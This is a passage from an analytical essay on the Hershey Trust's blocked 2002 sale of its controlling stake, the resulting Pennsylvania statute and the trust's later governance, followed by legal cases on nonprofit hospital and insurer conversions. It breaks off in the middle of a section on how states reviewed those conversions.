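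The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as that of a typical college or independent school. On appeal, Attorney General Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified. They argued only that nobody had shown it needed to diversify within days or weeks.

### Judge Morgan's injunction

The bids were due in mid-September, and the trustees could have signed a contract within a day or two of receiving them. So on August 23 Fisher asked for an injunction. Morgan held a hearing on September 3, granted the injunction the next day, and explained his reasons on September 10.

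Morgan's order barred the trustees from any agreement or understanding that "would or could commit" them to dispose of any of their Hershey shares. Bidders could keep preparing offers. The trustees had argued that there was no sale to stop yet because they were only exploring their options. Morgan called this argument "an affront to the intelligence", since companies had already toured the plants and read confidential documents at the trustees' invitation.

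Morgan relied on Richard Zimmerman, a former Hershey chief executive, for evidence of the harm to the town. Zimmerman testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing duplicate plants. Morgan also preferred "an independent witness" to the trustees' investment banker on whether a delay would scare off bidders. He apparently meant Zimmerman, who was hardly neutral because he was one of the former trustees who had publicly opposed the sale in July.

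Morgan's strongest reason for the injunction was that it would only postpone the sale, while a completed sale could not be reversed. That reasoning would apply to almost any sale of a controlling stake. It was less clear whether Fisher's legal case was strong enough to justify even a temporary order.

Morgan thought he had two grounds for stopping the sale. The first was Fisher's argument. Morgan wrote that property given to charity is "in a measure public property" and that the attorney general could ask whether a sale would hurt the public, even if the deed allowed the sale. Trustees must usually ignore the interests of outsiders, but Morgan knew of no case that applied this rule against an attorney general making such a claim. He also cited no case in which an attorney general had blocked a sale to protect a company town.

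The second, more conventional, was that trustees with broad discretion can still abuse it. Morgan questioned why these trustees were selling at all, since their own adviser admitted that the school had always had enough money. Nobody had explained why they needed to sell every share, or why a one-time premium was worth permanently losing control of the company. Hershey had kept his chocolate shares as essentially the trust's only asset until he died in 1945, and Morgan thought the sale might be contrary to his intentions.

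He also found a weakness in the claim that the law required diversification. Pennsylvania had no such requirement until 1999, when the legislature introduced one but exempted existing trusts, including Hershey's. The trustees' adviser did not know about the exemption. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the general duty of prudence, which did cover old trusts, would usually require diversification anyway. Even if they are wrong, the exemption did not prevent the trustees from choosing to diversify.

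Morgan's reading of Milton Hershey's intentions is debatable too. He wrote that Hershey cared about both children and his community, and noted that Hershey had set up a separate foundation for residents' education and another trust to support the local school district. One could draw the opposite conclusion from those gifts, since they show that Hershey knew how to write a deed to help the town when he wanted to.

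### The appeal

The trustees appealed on September 5 to the Commonwealth Court, which hears appeals in cases brought by the state government. Legal experts quoted in newspapers expected the trustees to win.

At the hearing, President Judge James Gardner Colins seemed worried about Fisher's theory. He said it could turn the attorney general into "sort of a super trustee" and asked why the attorney general's office would manage money better than the trustees and their expert advisers. Fisher's deputy, Jerry Pappert, replied that "we're managing different clients," meaning that his office was looking after the public.

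But Colins and three of the other four judges on the case then upheld the injunction. The court would reverse a preliminary injunction only if there were no "apparently reasonable grounds" for Morgan's decision, so it could uphold this one without agreeing with him. The majority called the limits of the attorney general's authority an important issue, but not the focus of its review.

The majority found three grounds for the injunction reasonable. The injunction kept things as they were, prevented an irreversible sale before the court had resolved the dispute, and avoided a greater injury than it might cause. The majority required little on the merits. It stated the usual rule that the party seeking an injunction must be likely to win, but then accepted Morgan's view that raising "substantial legal questions" is enough when the other requirements are met. It did not explain how to reconcile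 these two tests, which differ because a claim can raise a serious question and still be likely to lose. It ordered Morgan to decide the underlying case within 30 days.

Judge Pellegrini, the only dissenter, accepted that Morgan's decision was reasonable but thought it was wrong in law. He thought the attorney general could step in if trustees violated the terms of the trust or if those terms were against the public interest, and that Fisher had shown neither. He read the precedents as allowing the attorney general to protect the trust's beneficiaries, here the school's pupils, but not the public at large. He also read a Pennsylvania statute as letting courts restrain a sale only when the deed had not authorized it. Morgan had rejected that reading because it would allow trustees to abuse a power of sale with impunity.

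Pellegrini also objected to the timing. He wrote that nobody could know whether a contract would hurt the town until the trustees had negotiated it. He thought Morgan's order was so broad that it even stopped the trustees from reaching a deal to bring to court for approval.

### The trustees back down

The bids that arrived during the appeal gave some support to Pellegrini's point about timing. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, offered $12.5 billion in cash and stock, or about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury together offered $10.5 billion, or about $75 a share. Morgan had made his findings before anyone had seen either offer, basing them on what buyers generally do after paying a premium. A judge who had the Wrigley contract could have asked whether its promises were enforceable and how long they would last.

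On September 17 the trustees met for ten hours in a Valley Forge hotel, where William Wrigley made his case in person. Shortly before midnight the trustees announced that they had voted 10–7 to reject both bids and end the sale. The appeals court released its decision the next day, so the trustees did not know they had lost the appeal when they voted.

The board officially rejected the Wrigley deal because it would still have left 36% of the trust's assets in the combined company. That was a fair objection, but keeping the shares left a much higher percentage of the trust's assets in Hershey. One skeptic told the New York Times that the trustees would have turned down $110 a share from any buyer. By then the chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his house. Several trustees also felt betrayed by Fisher, whose office had earlier urged them to diversify.

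The injunction probably mattered more for the time it gave opponents than for what it prohibited. The trustees could have waited for the appeal and then for a ruling from Morgan, but they would have spent those weeks facing a hostile town, both candidates for governor and a legislature drafting a bill to stop them.

In late September the board's chairman promised Fisher in writing that the trust would not sell control without first notifying his office and getting the Orphans' Court's approval. The full board ratified the promise on October 2 and asked Morgan to dismiss the case as moot, arguing that no live dispute remained.

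Morgan agreed on October 16 and dissolved the injunction, but he ordered the trustees to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any future intention to sell the controlling interest. He warned that if the board broke its promise and hid a sale, it would be acting in bad faith and its members would lose their positions. He also said that the board was unusually large and that too many members lived lives "distant and disconnected" from the charity. He recommended a smaller board with more local members, as in Milton Hershey's time.

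On November 14 Fisher, who had just lost the election, announced that ten trustees were leaving the board, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new members from central Pennsylvania joined, giving local residents a majority. No judge had found that any of the departing trustees had broken a duty.

### The statute that followed

The legislature passed Fisher's bill in October by 48–1 in the Senate and 154–43 in the House, and the governor signed it on November 6. Under the bill's original version, if the attorney general challenged a sale, trustees had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary either to keep the company economically viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose. Trustees selling a profitable company like Hershey would have struggled to meet that test.

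In 2004 the legislature amended the law and moved the burden of proof to the attorney general. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Prudent investor rule* (2021) contains the amended version. Its special procedure applies to a charitable trust that meets all of these conditions:

- most of its beneficiaries are at a principal location in Pennsylvania;
- it has a majority of the votes for the board of a publicly traded company;
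- it received that company as an asset from its founder.

Before completing any deal that would end its voting control, such a trust must give the attorney general at least 60 days' notice and direct the company to give its employees in Pennsylvania at least 30 days' notice. The attorney general has 30 days after being notified to go to court. If trustees gave notice on March 1, for example, the attorney general would have until March 31 to sue. If no suit came, they could complete the deal on April 30.

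A suit filed in time suspends the trustees' authority to complete the deal. This gives the attorney general a considerable advantage over 2002, when Fisher had to win an injunction to stop the sale. If a court then issues an injunction, the trustees may not go ahead until they settle with the attorney general or a court lifts the injunction in an order that is no longer appealable as of right.

To win, the attorney general must prove that two things are more likely than not. The first is that the deal is unnecessary for the company's future economic viability, which should be easy to prove when the company is healthy. The second is that blocking the deal is necessary, either to avoid harm to the trust's charitable purpose or to keep the trustees from violating their general duties as investors.

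Fisher's argument about the town entered the law as part of those general duties. Trustees must now consider, where relevant, an asset's "economic impact as a principal business enterprise" on the community where the charity's beneficiary is located. Gadsden contrasts this with the state's rule for nonprofit corporations, whose directors may consider the community but do not have to.

Still, the town's economy is only part of one of the eight factors the statute lists, which also include the trust's need for cash and the likely tax consequences. Trustees must consider the community but need not put it first. A board that carefully studied the effect on the town and then decided to sell would have a reasonable defense, although a local judge might disagree.

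The law also protects the trustees from liability if they diversify by selling shares they don't need for control, even if they receive no control premium, as long as the price is commercially reasonable and they reasonably concluded that the law allowed the sale. If a court approves a sale of control, it must ensure that state rules on severance pay and existing labor contracts apply to the company afterwards.

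## Did stopping the Hershey sale help the charity?

Klick and Sitkoff estimate from movements in the company's share price that stopping the sale cost the Hershey trust about $850 million. They conclude that Fisher's intervention hurt the poor children the trust exists to serve. Their evidence that the trust lost money is strong, but it is less clear that the children lost anything, because the school already had more money than it was using.

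### What the share price did

Hershey's shares closed at $62.50 on July 24, 2002. The next day the plan to sell became public, and they closed at $78.30. On September 18, the first trading day after the trustees gave up the sale, the price fell from $73.81 to $65.00.

Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to news about a company. An event study is meant to remove those movements. It estimates what a share would have returned on an ordinary day, given how the whole market moved, and subtracts that from its actual return to get the "abnormal return". The method assumes that prices reflect public news quickly and that a share's relationship to the market stays fairly stable over short periods.

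Klick and Sitkoff used the S&P 500 index to represent the market. From the 100 trading days before the announcement they estimated two numbers for Hershey: its usual return on a day when the market was flat (λ), and how much it usually moved for each 1% move in the market (φ). Then, for each day:

expected return = λ + φ × market return

They applied this formula from July 25 to September 18, which they count as 38 trading days. Three dates mattered most.

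| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Plan to sell becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| September 4 | Judge Morgan grants the injunction | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| September 18 | Market reacts to the end of the sale | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

(The last row is off by 0.1 because of rounding.) Hershey's abnormal returns had a daily standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. The jump on July 25 was 21 times that size, and the fall on September 18 was almost ten times that size.

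A study of one company is noisier than a study of many, and by the usual test, six of the ten days before the announcement also had statistically significant abnormal returns. Klick and Sitkoff therefore ran the same calculation on 600 random days from the years before and after the sale attempt. July 25 and September 18 still stood out clearly. The fall on the day of the injunction did not, because a change that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time and the usual cutoff is 5%. They also noticed that Cadbury Schweppes, Tootsie Roll and ConAgra had unusually good days on July 25, so something else may have been lifting food companies' shares. Allowing for that reduces Hershey's abnormal return that day to 22.6%, which is still very large.

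The results contradict the argument Fisher's lawyers made to the appeals court that nothing suggested the shares would be priced differently without a sale.

### From the share price to $850 million

Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders combined about $2.7 billion. To help check whether that is plausible, Wrigley's offer of $12.5 billion, or $89 a share, implies that Hershey had about 140 million shares.

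| Measure | Per share | All shareholders | Trust's 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall on September 18 | $8.81 | $1.2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Rise on July 25 | $15.80 | $2.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Estimated loss from blocking the sale | about $19 | $2.7 billion | about $0.85 billion |
| Wrigley's offer minus the price on September 18 | $24 | $3.4 billion | $1.1 billion |

The fall on September 18 is probably too low a measure, because investors had already marked the shares down for the risk that the sale would fail. The rise on July 25 is probably also too low, since nobody could be sure on the first day that a sale would happen. Wrigley's offer may be too high, because Wrigley was paying partly in its own shares, which might have lost value. The $2.7 billion estimate falls between these figures and seems reasonable.

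The trust held 77% of the votes but owned only 32% of the company. The trustees had asked for bids for the whole company, and a merger would have exchanged everyone's shares at once. If every share fetched the same price, the trust would have received 32% of the $2.7 billion gain, or $864 million. That is close to the $850 million loss that Klick and Sitkoff report for the trust, which was about 15% of its value. Outside investors bore the other $1.85 billion of the loss, and Fisher had no duty to protect them.

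If protecting the town cost $850 million, that is about $67,000 per resident. Fisher's campaign advertisements claimed that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs. If he did, the trust paid about $140,000 per job.

### Why the shares rose

Klick and Sitkoff blame the trustees as well as Fisher. They argue that if the trustees had been using their votes to make the company as valuable as possible, news that the trust planned to sell should not have raised the share price.

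One explanation is that the trust's dependence on Hershey had made the company too cautious. Suppose Hershey can choose between a certain gain of $100 and a 60% chance of $200, which is worth $120 on average. An investor with many holdings prefers the gamble, but trustees with half their money in one company may prefer the certain $100. This seems to have happened after the Second World War, when Milton Hershey's successor at the company worried about how swings in the cocoa market would affect the trust. He rationed chocolate during a boom in demand and built silos for a huge reserve of beans.

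Another explanation is that buyers were willing to overpay. Klick and Sitkoff answer that, in that case, the trustees should have sold. Either way, keeping the company left the trust poorer than it could have been.

That is convincing for the trust, but they also treat the $2.7 billion as a loss to society, which is harder to defend. If Wrigley was overpaying, its own shareholders would have lost what Hershey's gained. If Wrigley planned to save money by closing a plant, some of the gain would have come from its workers. Hershey's share price doesn't measure either loss.

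### Would the school have used the money?

In exchange for the $850 million, the trust also kept control of the company, which it could sell later, perhaps for more. About a year after the sale collapsed, Hershey's shares were back at the price they had reached while it was pending, though Klick and Sitkoff note that other chocolate companies' shares had risen similarly. But the option to sell was worth less than before because the new statute made a sale harder.

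More money would have helped children only if the trustees had spent it on them. Yoshimori (2022), in *Looking a Gift Horse in the Mouth*, puts the school's cost at about $139,000 a year per child, including college scholarships. If the trustees had spent 5% of the extra $850 million each year, they could have paid for about 300 more children, a large increase for a school that reported 1,300 pupils in 2005.

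But they probably would not have done so. The school's officers said it already had more than enough money. A biography of Milton Hershey cited by Klick and Sitkoff reports that the school served no more children at the start of 2005 than in 1963. Klick and Sitkoff themselves doubt that a trust with so much money and so small a mission deserves its tax exemption. The criticism is fair, but it weakens their claim about the children, because a charity that isn't using its money loses little in the short run by having less of it.

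Diversification is a better argument for the sale. In the year to July 2001, Hershey shares made up half of the trust's assets but provided only 36% of its investment income. Selling them would probably have given the school a higher and steadier income, even if the buyer had paid no premium. A badly timed collapse in the chocolate business would have hurt the children no matter how much money the trustees were hoarding.

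### The town's claim and the deed

Fisher's defenders can point to Kurie (2025), an anthropologist who grew up in Hershey and later returned to study it. In *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, he describes how workers, residents and local businesses came to rely on the trust's control of the company. He thinks a charity that controls a major corporation needs the confidence of more people than its direct beneficiaries. He also thinks a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have led to relocation or downsizing.

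Nobody can test that prediction now. Wrigley might have broken its promise to keep the local factories open, but the trust's control didn't guarantee that they would stay open either. In 2007 Hershey, still controlled by the trust, announced layoffs, plant closings in the United States and a new factory in Mexico.

The deed gives the town's defenders some support. Its 1909 terms require the school to stay permanently in Derry Township, which includes the town of Hershey. Orphans from the three nearest counties had priority for admission, followed by those from the rest of Pennsylvania and then the rest of the country. But the deed does not tie the company to the area in the same way, since it leaves the trustees free to sell, and it reserves the trust's income exclusively for the school.

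In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, the lawyer E. Daniel Larkin makes the legal case against Fisher. He accepts that Hershey deliberately put the town, the companies and the school in one place, and that a trustee could reasonably have voted for or against the sale. But he rejects as "nonsense" Fisher's theory that trustees breach their duty if they harm the local economy. Fisher relied partly on *Barnwell's Estate*, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 1921 that a trust for a single school was charitable because it would tend to promote the well-being of an indefinite number of people. Larkin thinks this ruling supports the trustees' argument that the public benefits from such a trust only through the school.

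A more modest argument for the town is that a school that can never move has its own reasons to care whether its neighbors have jobs and whether they resent it. Klick and Sitkoff quote an American Law Institute example, based on Hershey, in which the community's goodwill benefits the school, though financial risk may far outweigh that benefit. The trustees could therefore have considered the town because of its effect on the school. Fisher went well beyond that by treating harm to the town as a reason in itself.

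Other scholars thought the duty to consider the town, which the legislature adopted in 2002, broke with existing law. Klick and Sitkoff cite Mark Sidel's article *The Struggle for Hershey* (2003), which describes the statute's position as one "seemingly taken by no other state". They also cite Marion Fremont-Smith, an authority on nonprofit law, who thought the statute came close to perverting the intent of many donors. The legislature was entitled to make Pennsylvania charities consider their neighbors, but in doing so it added a duty that the Hersheys had left out.

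Judged by the trust deed, Fisher protected neither the charity's money nor its mission. His intervention mainly benefited the town, which an elected official can legitimately care about, but the school's endowment paid for it.

### How the trustees behaved afterwards

Fisher's intervention might still have helped the school if the trustees who kept the company had then run the charity better. The new board was more local, but its problems continued.

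The state agreed on reforms with the trustees in 2013. Three years later it was investigating them again, over how much the trust spent and how long its board members had served, according to Reuters' *Mondelez's Bid May Find Gaps in Hershey's Armor* (2016). That year the trust fired its executive vice president, who had pleaded guilty to wire fraud connected with campaign contributions. It also fired its chief compliance officer after the leak of a letter he had written about the board's feuds. A former chairman had faced an internal conflict-of-interest investigation for helping his son get an internship at a firm that managed some of the trust's money.

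The attorney general's office threatened to go to court to remove trustees unless they agreed to reforms by the end of July. They did so in principle a week before the deadline. Reuters' *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016) gives the terms, as described by people familiar with them:

- three trustees would leave by the end of 2016, and two more, including the chairwoman, by the end of 2017;
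- trustees would serve for no more than ten years;
- the trust would cap their pay, though not what they earned from Hershey and other affiliates;
- the attorney general would have 30 days to object to any new trustee.

These were real changes, and the state got them without a trial. But the reported terms dealt with who sat on the board and what they earned, and did not include teaching more children or owning less Hershey stock. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies philanthropy, calls the settlements of 2003, 2013 and 2016 marginal because none addressed what it considers the main problem, that the school had far too much money for its purpose.

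The attorney general's office was able to negotiate term limits, so it could probably have asked for an enrollment target too. A board is normally free to decide how fast its school should grow, which would be a good reason for the office not to seek a target in court. But in a negotiation, the office can ask for more than a judge would order.

Attorney General Kathleen Kane, whose office oversaw the charity, had lost her law license and was awaiting a criminal trial. "A broken oversight office can't fix a broken charity," said Ric Fouad, an alumnus who had campaigned for deeper reforms.

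### The Mondelez bid

Meanwhile, Mondelez, which makes Oreo cookies and Cadbury chocolate, offered $23 billion for Hershey. Hershey's board unanimously rejected the offer on June 30, 2016. The trust, with 81% of the votes, could have stopped a sale anyway. Joël Glenn Brenner, who had written a book about Hershey and its rival Mars, told Reuters that the investigations and the chaos in Kane's office might make both the trust and the state less determined to resist a sale.

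The trust also ended talks about a deal with Cadbury in 2007 and stopped Hershey from bidding for Cadbury in 2010. The 2010 decision fits the theory that the trust held the company back, though the trustees may simply have thought Cadbury was a bad purchase.

By 2016 Hershey shares made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, up from less than 60% in 2002. This worsened the lack of diversification that Fisher's own lawyers had conceded in 2002.

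### The trust today

The trustees' bet on Hershey has turned out well so far. The endowment grew from more than $12 billion in 2016 to more than $17 billion in 2020, and Tiarsmith puts it at about $23.6 billion (*In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock*, 2026). According to Kurie, the trust still had roughly 80% of the votes in the company and about 28% of its equity in 2025.

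The endowment has grown by about 6% a year since 2002, after paying for the school. That doesn't prove keeping the company was the better choice, because a large bet on one company can pay off and still have been imprudent. At the same growth rate, the $850 million lost when the sale was stopped would now be worth about $3.4 billion.

Still, the trustees' spending decisions have probably limited the number of children the trust helps much more than the failed sale did. Yoshimori reports about 2,000 pupils. At $139,000 each, they cost $278 million a year, or 1.6% of the endowment in 2020. The trust is exempt from the 5% payout rule for private foundations. That rule would have required it to spend about $850 million a year, as much as it lost by not selling in 2002.

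The trustees have since found another way to reach more children. In 2020 the Orphans' Court, which had rejected their teacher-training institute, allowed the school and the trust company to put $350 million, about 2% of the endowment at the time, into early childhood education. Milton Hershey School's *Catherine Hershey Schools for Early Learning Opens First Lancaster County Center* (2026) announces the opening of one of the resulting centers in July 2026.

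## What happened when nonprofit hospitals and insurers were sold?

Unlike the Hershey school, a nonprofit hospital that sells its business gives up the activity it exists to do. Since the 1980s, hundreds of American hospitals and several large health insurers have gone from nonprofit to for-profit ownership. State officials got better at keeping the sale money in charity, but they seldom kept the hospital or insurer under a charity's control.

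### Why so many charities sold

Health Progress, a Catholic health care magazine, counted about 34 hospital conversions in 1994 and 59 in 1995, up from an average of nine a year in the previous decade. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported more than 60 in 1996. From 1990 to 1996, 192 of the country's more than 5,000 nonprofit hospitals converted, about 4%.

Many of the hospitals were short of money. Judge Bernard Fried describes the pressures on one New York hospital in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (1999). Patients were having surgery without staying overnight, private insurers were paying less, and Congress cut Medicare payments in 1997. For-profit chains such as Columbia/HCA were looking for hospitals to buy and could raise money by selling shares. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana write in *Corporate behavior when running the firm for stakeholders* (2023), a draft paper,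 that conversion was usually a last resort to avoid closing. Some towns might therefore have been left without a hospital if theirs had not converted.

Health insurers more often converted in order to grow. In 1994 the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association dropped its rule that plans using its name had to be nonprofit, which allowed some of the largest conversions.

### How insiders can set a low price

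A nonprofit has no shares, so it has no market price. If its managers want to buy it, they may know much more about its value than the board that is supposed to bargain with them.

Suppose a nonprofit health plan earns $10 million a year and owns $25 million in cash and buildings. Investors are paying 15 times earnings for similar companies. The plan's managers offer to buy it for $30 million, and an appraiser they chose calls the price generous because it exceeds the value of the cash and buildings. A year later the managers sell shares to the public at 15 times earnings, which values the company at $150 million, so the charity has lost $120 million.

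An auction would probably have shown that the price was too low. Another solution is to pay the charity in shares. If it had received 80% of the new company's stock, it would have held shares worth $120 million a year later, regardless of any error in the appraisal.

California used a version of this when Health Net, a nonprofit health plan, converted to a for-profit company in 1992 and its managers were among the buyers. The new California Wellness Foundation received about $300 million and shares in the company, which protected the charity's money because it could gain if the price turned out to be low. The shares carried no votes, so they gave the foundation no say in how Health Net treated patients.

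### Blue Cross of California

In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It sold about a fifth of the subsidiary's shares to the public for roughly $500 million, valuing WellPoint at about $2.5 billion.

Blue Cross at first said it owed no large sum to charity. The nonprofit still existed and still owned four fifths of WellPoint, so it argued that no conversion had taken place. But WellPoint now had outside shareholders who expected profits, and the nonprofit had little left to do except own it. Consumer groups and state legislators objected to Blue Cross's position.

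California's Department of Corporations, rather than the attorney general, had the main power here because it licensed health plans and Blue Cross needed its approval. The department allowed the 1993 restructuring without requiring a charitable endowment, but later insisted that the public receive the full value of the nonprofit's assets.

Such divided authority is common. Consumer Reports' *Nonprofit Conversion*, a guide for community groups, describes insurance commissioners, attorneys general and health officials each reviewing part of a deal, with gaps between their reviews. An insurance commissioner, for example, looks after policyholders and may not consider it part of the job to ask what the charity should be paid. But a licensing agency can have more leverage than an attorney general, because the company needs the agency's permission, which the agency can refuse without first winning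 a lawsuit.

In 1996 Blue Cross completed its conversion and endowed two foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment, with more than $3 billion in cash and WellPoint stock. The HealthCare Foundation was to sell the stock over time and pass 80% of the proceeds to the Endowment.

The conversion protected the charity's assets very well, and critics of OpenAI's restructuring later cited it as a precedent. Its effect on Blue Cross's original mission is harder to defend. A $3 billion foundation that spends 5% a year gives away $150 million, or less than $5 for each Californian at the time. That can pay for many clinics, but it cannot replace a nonprofit insurer that sets premiums and decides which claims to pay for millions of members. But Blue Cross had arguably long behaved much like its for-profit competitors. If so, the public gave up little and gained two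 large foundations.

### Queen of Angels and the clinics

Courts had already considered how far a charity may shift its money from running a hospital to other uses. In a 1977 California case, the state objected to such a plan even though its purpose was plainly charitable.

Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles was a nonprofit corporation closely tied to an order of Franciscan sisters. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a private company for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The annual rent was at least $800,000 at first and at least $1 million after that. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city.

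In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, the trial court approved the lease, but the appeal court reversed in an opinion by Presiding Justice Kaus. The corporation's articles listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity", but Kaus read all of them as depending on a hospital. The corporation had also run a hospital since 1927, raised money for it, and told the tax authorities that running it was its business. It could open clinics as well, but it could not stop running the hospital to do so.

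Kaus assumed the clinics were a worthy use of the money but held that this made no difference. He relied on an earlier California case about a college of osteopathy whose trustees wanted to teach conventional medicine instead. If Queen of Angels abandoned the hospital, its assets would go to the successors named in its articles, the first of which was a hospital in Santa Barbara.

The court would have rejected the lease even at a higher rent, so the case is a strong precedent for protecting a charity's mission. But the rule can be hard on a charity whose original work no longer makes sense, for example, when its neighborhood needs clinics more than another hospital.

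The court did protect the charity's money in a second part of the case. The sisters' order had claimed $16 million for past work, and the board settled by promising $200 a month to every sister over 70, whether or not she had worked at Queen of Angels. Payments to the 129 eligible sisters would have cost $309,600 in the first year. The court struck the agreement down because the hospital had already paid everything the order asked for when the sisters did the work. But it allowed a fee for arranging the lease, even though part of the fee was to go to a lawyer who was also a hospital director. Kaus called the dual role "legal and professional dynamite" but accepted that the lawyer had made the proper disclosures.

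### Hahnemann and the Michigan joint venture

*Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986) gave Massachusetts charities more freedom. The board of a Boston hospital wanted to sell it and use the proceeds to make health care grants. The hospital and the attorney general filed complaints on the same day in February 1985, each asking the court to declare what the law allowed.

The court accepted that a charity could sell its hospital and amend its purposes, but the charity still had to use the gifts it already had for its purposes at the time it received them. For example, the court said, donors to a home for abandoned animals would not expect a later board to turn the home over to animal experiments.

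The Massachusetts rule therefore protects the purpose by attaching it to the money, so the hospital itself can be sold. This is less restrictive than the California rule, but someone has to work out which money was received for which purpose. If a hospital earned most of its assets from patients' bills, the donors' expectations may apply to only a small part of those assets.

In *Kelley v. Michigan Affiliated Healthcare System* (1996), the charity planned to put its Lansing hospital into a joint venture owned equally with Columbia/HCA, rather than sell it outright. Attorney General Frank Kelley sued, and a trial judge ruled that Michigan law did not let a charity commit its assets to a business run for private profit. A higher price would not have resolved this objection, because it concerned how the assets would be used.

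The ruling is relevant to any charity that shares ownership of a company with investors, but it was a trial judge's reading of one state's statutes and does not bind courts elsewhere. It may also encourage charities to sell their hospitals outright instead of keeping half ownership and some influence.

### The Manhattan eye hospital

The outcome of the New York case depended on both the sale price and the charity's purpose, and the case provides the most detailed account of how a board can persuade itself to sell.

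Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat Hospital had treated patients and trained specialists since 1869. In October 1998 a group of its doctors wrote to the board about mismanagement. One doctor testified that the board's president, Lindsay Herkness, asked him to get the letter withdrawn and threatened, "I'm going to sell the hospital." Herkness said he did not recall this.

In January 1999 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a nonprofit cancer center, unexpectedly offered to buy the hospital. The board hired an investment bank, Shattuck Hammond, for $100,000 plus 1% of the value of any transaction. A $41 million sale would have earned the bank another $410,000. The bank advised that the hospital's business had no value but that its three buildings on East 64th Street were worth a lot. At least two board members did not know that the bank would get the 1% only if there was a deal.

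An appraiser valued the buildings at $46 million to $55 million and said marketing them would take about a year. In May the board accepted $41 million from Sloan Kettering and a developer who planned apartments on part of the site. In a later ruling about the same contract, *64th Assoc., L.L.C. v Manhattan Eye, Ear, & Throat Hosp*, Fried (2006) notes that the board had another bid of $44 million.

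The board said it would use the money for clinics in poor neighborhoods, but it had not studied whether the clinics were needed or could work. It hired consultants to write a business plan only after the state health department asked for one.

The attorney general's office learned of the sale from the New York Times. Its lawyers wrote to the hospital repeatedly, urging it to treat all bidders fairly and warning that the office might oppose the deal. The board signed the contract anyway. Two other nonprofit hospital groups, Continuum and Lenox Hill, then offered to keep the hospital open. Continuum would cover the hospital's losses for five years and invest up to $15 million, and Lenox Hill would invest at least $3 million a year for ten years. When Continuum's chairman invited the attorney general's staff to a meeting, the hospital's banker refused to attend.

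Section 511 of New York's nonprofit law required a charity that wanted to sell substantially all of its assets to satisfy a court that the terms were fair and that the sale would promote its purposes, so the burden was on the hospital. Fried refused permission for the sale in December 1999 after a 13-day hearing.

Fried accepted that the buildings might have been fairly valued. But the board had given no value to the working hospital or its name, although other institutions were willing to spend millions to keep it going. Fried's approach was unusual because the hospital was losing money. Continuum's offer would have helped patients more than the charity's finances, so his test of price already included some protection for the mission.

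Fried based his ruling on the charity's purpose on the duty of obedience, which requires a board to try first to preserve the original mission and to adopt a new one only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort". The board had instead received an offer for the buildings and then found a mission that would justify accepting it. Sloan Kettering would have used its part of the site for breast cancer care, but Fried held that the buyer's good plans were irrelevant.

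The court ruled before the hospital closed, but the hospital had already ended its residency programs and asked the state for permission to close. Fried thought that if the board had carried out its plan before coming to court, the court could hardly have brought the hospital back by refusing approval.

A committee of three trustees, two doctors and a union representative then considered new offers, with the attorney general's office as a nonvoting observer, according to Healio's *Judge preserves MEETH's charitable mission* (2000). The hospital was running out of money, so the committee had to move quickly. In February 2000 Fried approved Lenox Hill's plan to take over the hospital and keep it open at the same address.

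This is about as good a result as outside enforcement produces. It depended on a law that required the charity to get approval before selling and on other nonprofits that were willing to pay. Without a nonprofit like Lenox Hill, the hospital could have closed even after Fried blocked the sale.

The contract also said that the hospital could owe the buyers up to $1.6 million for their expenses if the court refused the sale. New York's highest court held in 2004 that a clause like this must be fair and serve the charity's purposes. Otherwise, a board could agree to terms that make it expensive for the charity if a judge refuses a sale.

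### The conversion statutes

Many early hospital sales were "nearly invisible", according to a report quoted in California Healthline's *Hospital Mergers*. As the number of sales grew, states passed laws specifically for them. Nebraska passed an early one in 1996, and about half the states eventually had such a law.

Fried quoted four questions that Nebraska's attorney general had to ask, and thought New York courts should ask them too:

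- Did the hospital use due diligence in deciding to sell, choosing a buyer and negotiating the terms?
- Did it follow a fair procedure, including getting suitable expert help?
- Did board members and experts disclose their conflicts of interest?
- Will the hospital receive reasonably fair value?

The Manhattan board would have struggled with all four questions. But a board could answer them perfectly and still sell a charity hospital to a chain that closes its emergency room, because the questions cover only the bargain and how the board reached it.

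Under some laws, the review also considers how a deal would affect people's access to care and includes at least one public meeting before the attorney general decides, according to Consumer Reports' *White Knights or Trojan Horses?* (2013), a study of ten hospital conversions. In Massachusetts, the attorney general must by law issue a statement on certain deals, as the office did in *Statement of the Attorney General as to The Deaconess Nashoba Hospital Transaction* (2002). Publishing the reasons lets residents see what the office examined and makes it harder to approve a deal without careful review.

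These laws differed most in whether an official could stop a conversion. Some required approval from the attorney general or another agency. Others only required notice or a hearing, or left the attorney general to challenge the deal in court, as is roughly the case for most charities outside health care.

### Did the reviews make a difference?

Herpfer and colleagues tested these differences with data on 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 became for-profit. Their sample includes hospitals owned by state and local governments as well as private nonprofits. They scored each state from 0 to 3, with one point each for requiring the attorney general's approval, another agency's approval, and a "certificate of need" (a state permit for major changes in health facilities). Scores changed 29 times, in 27 states.

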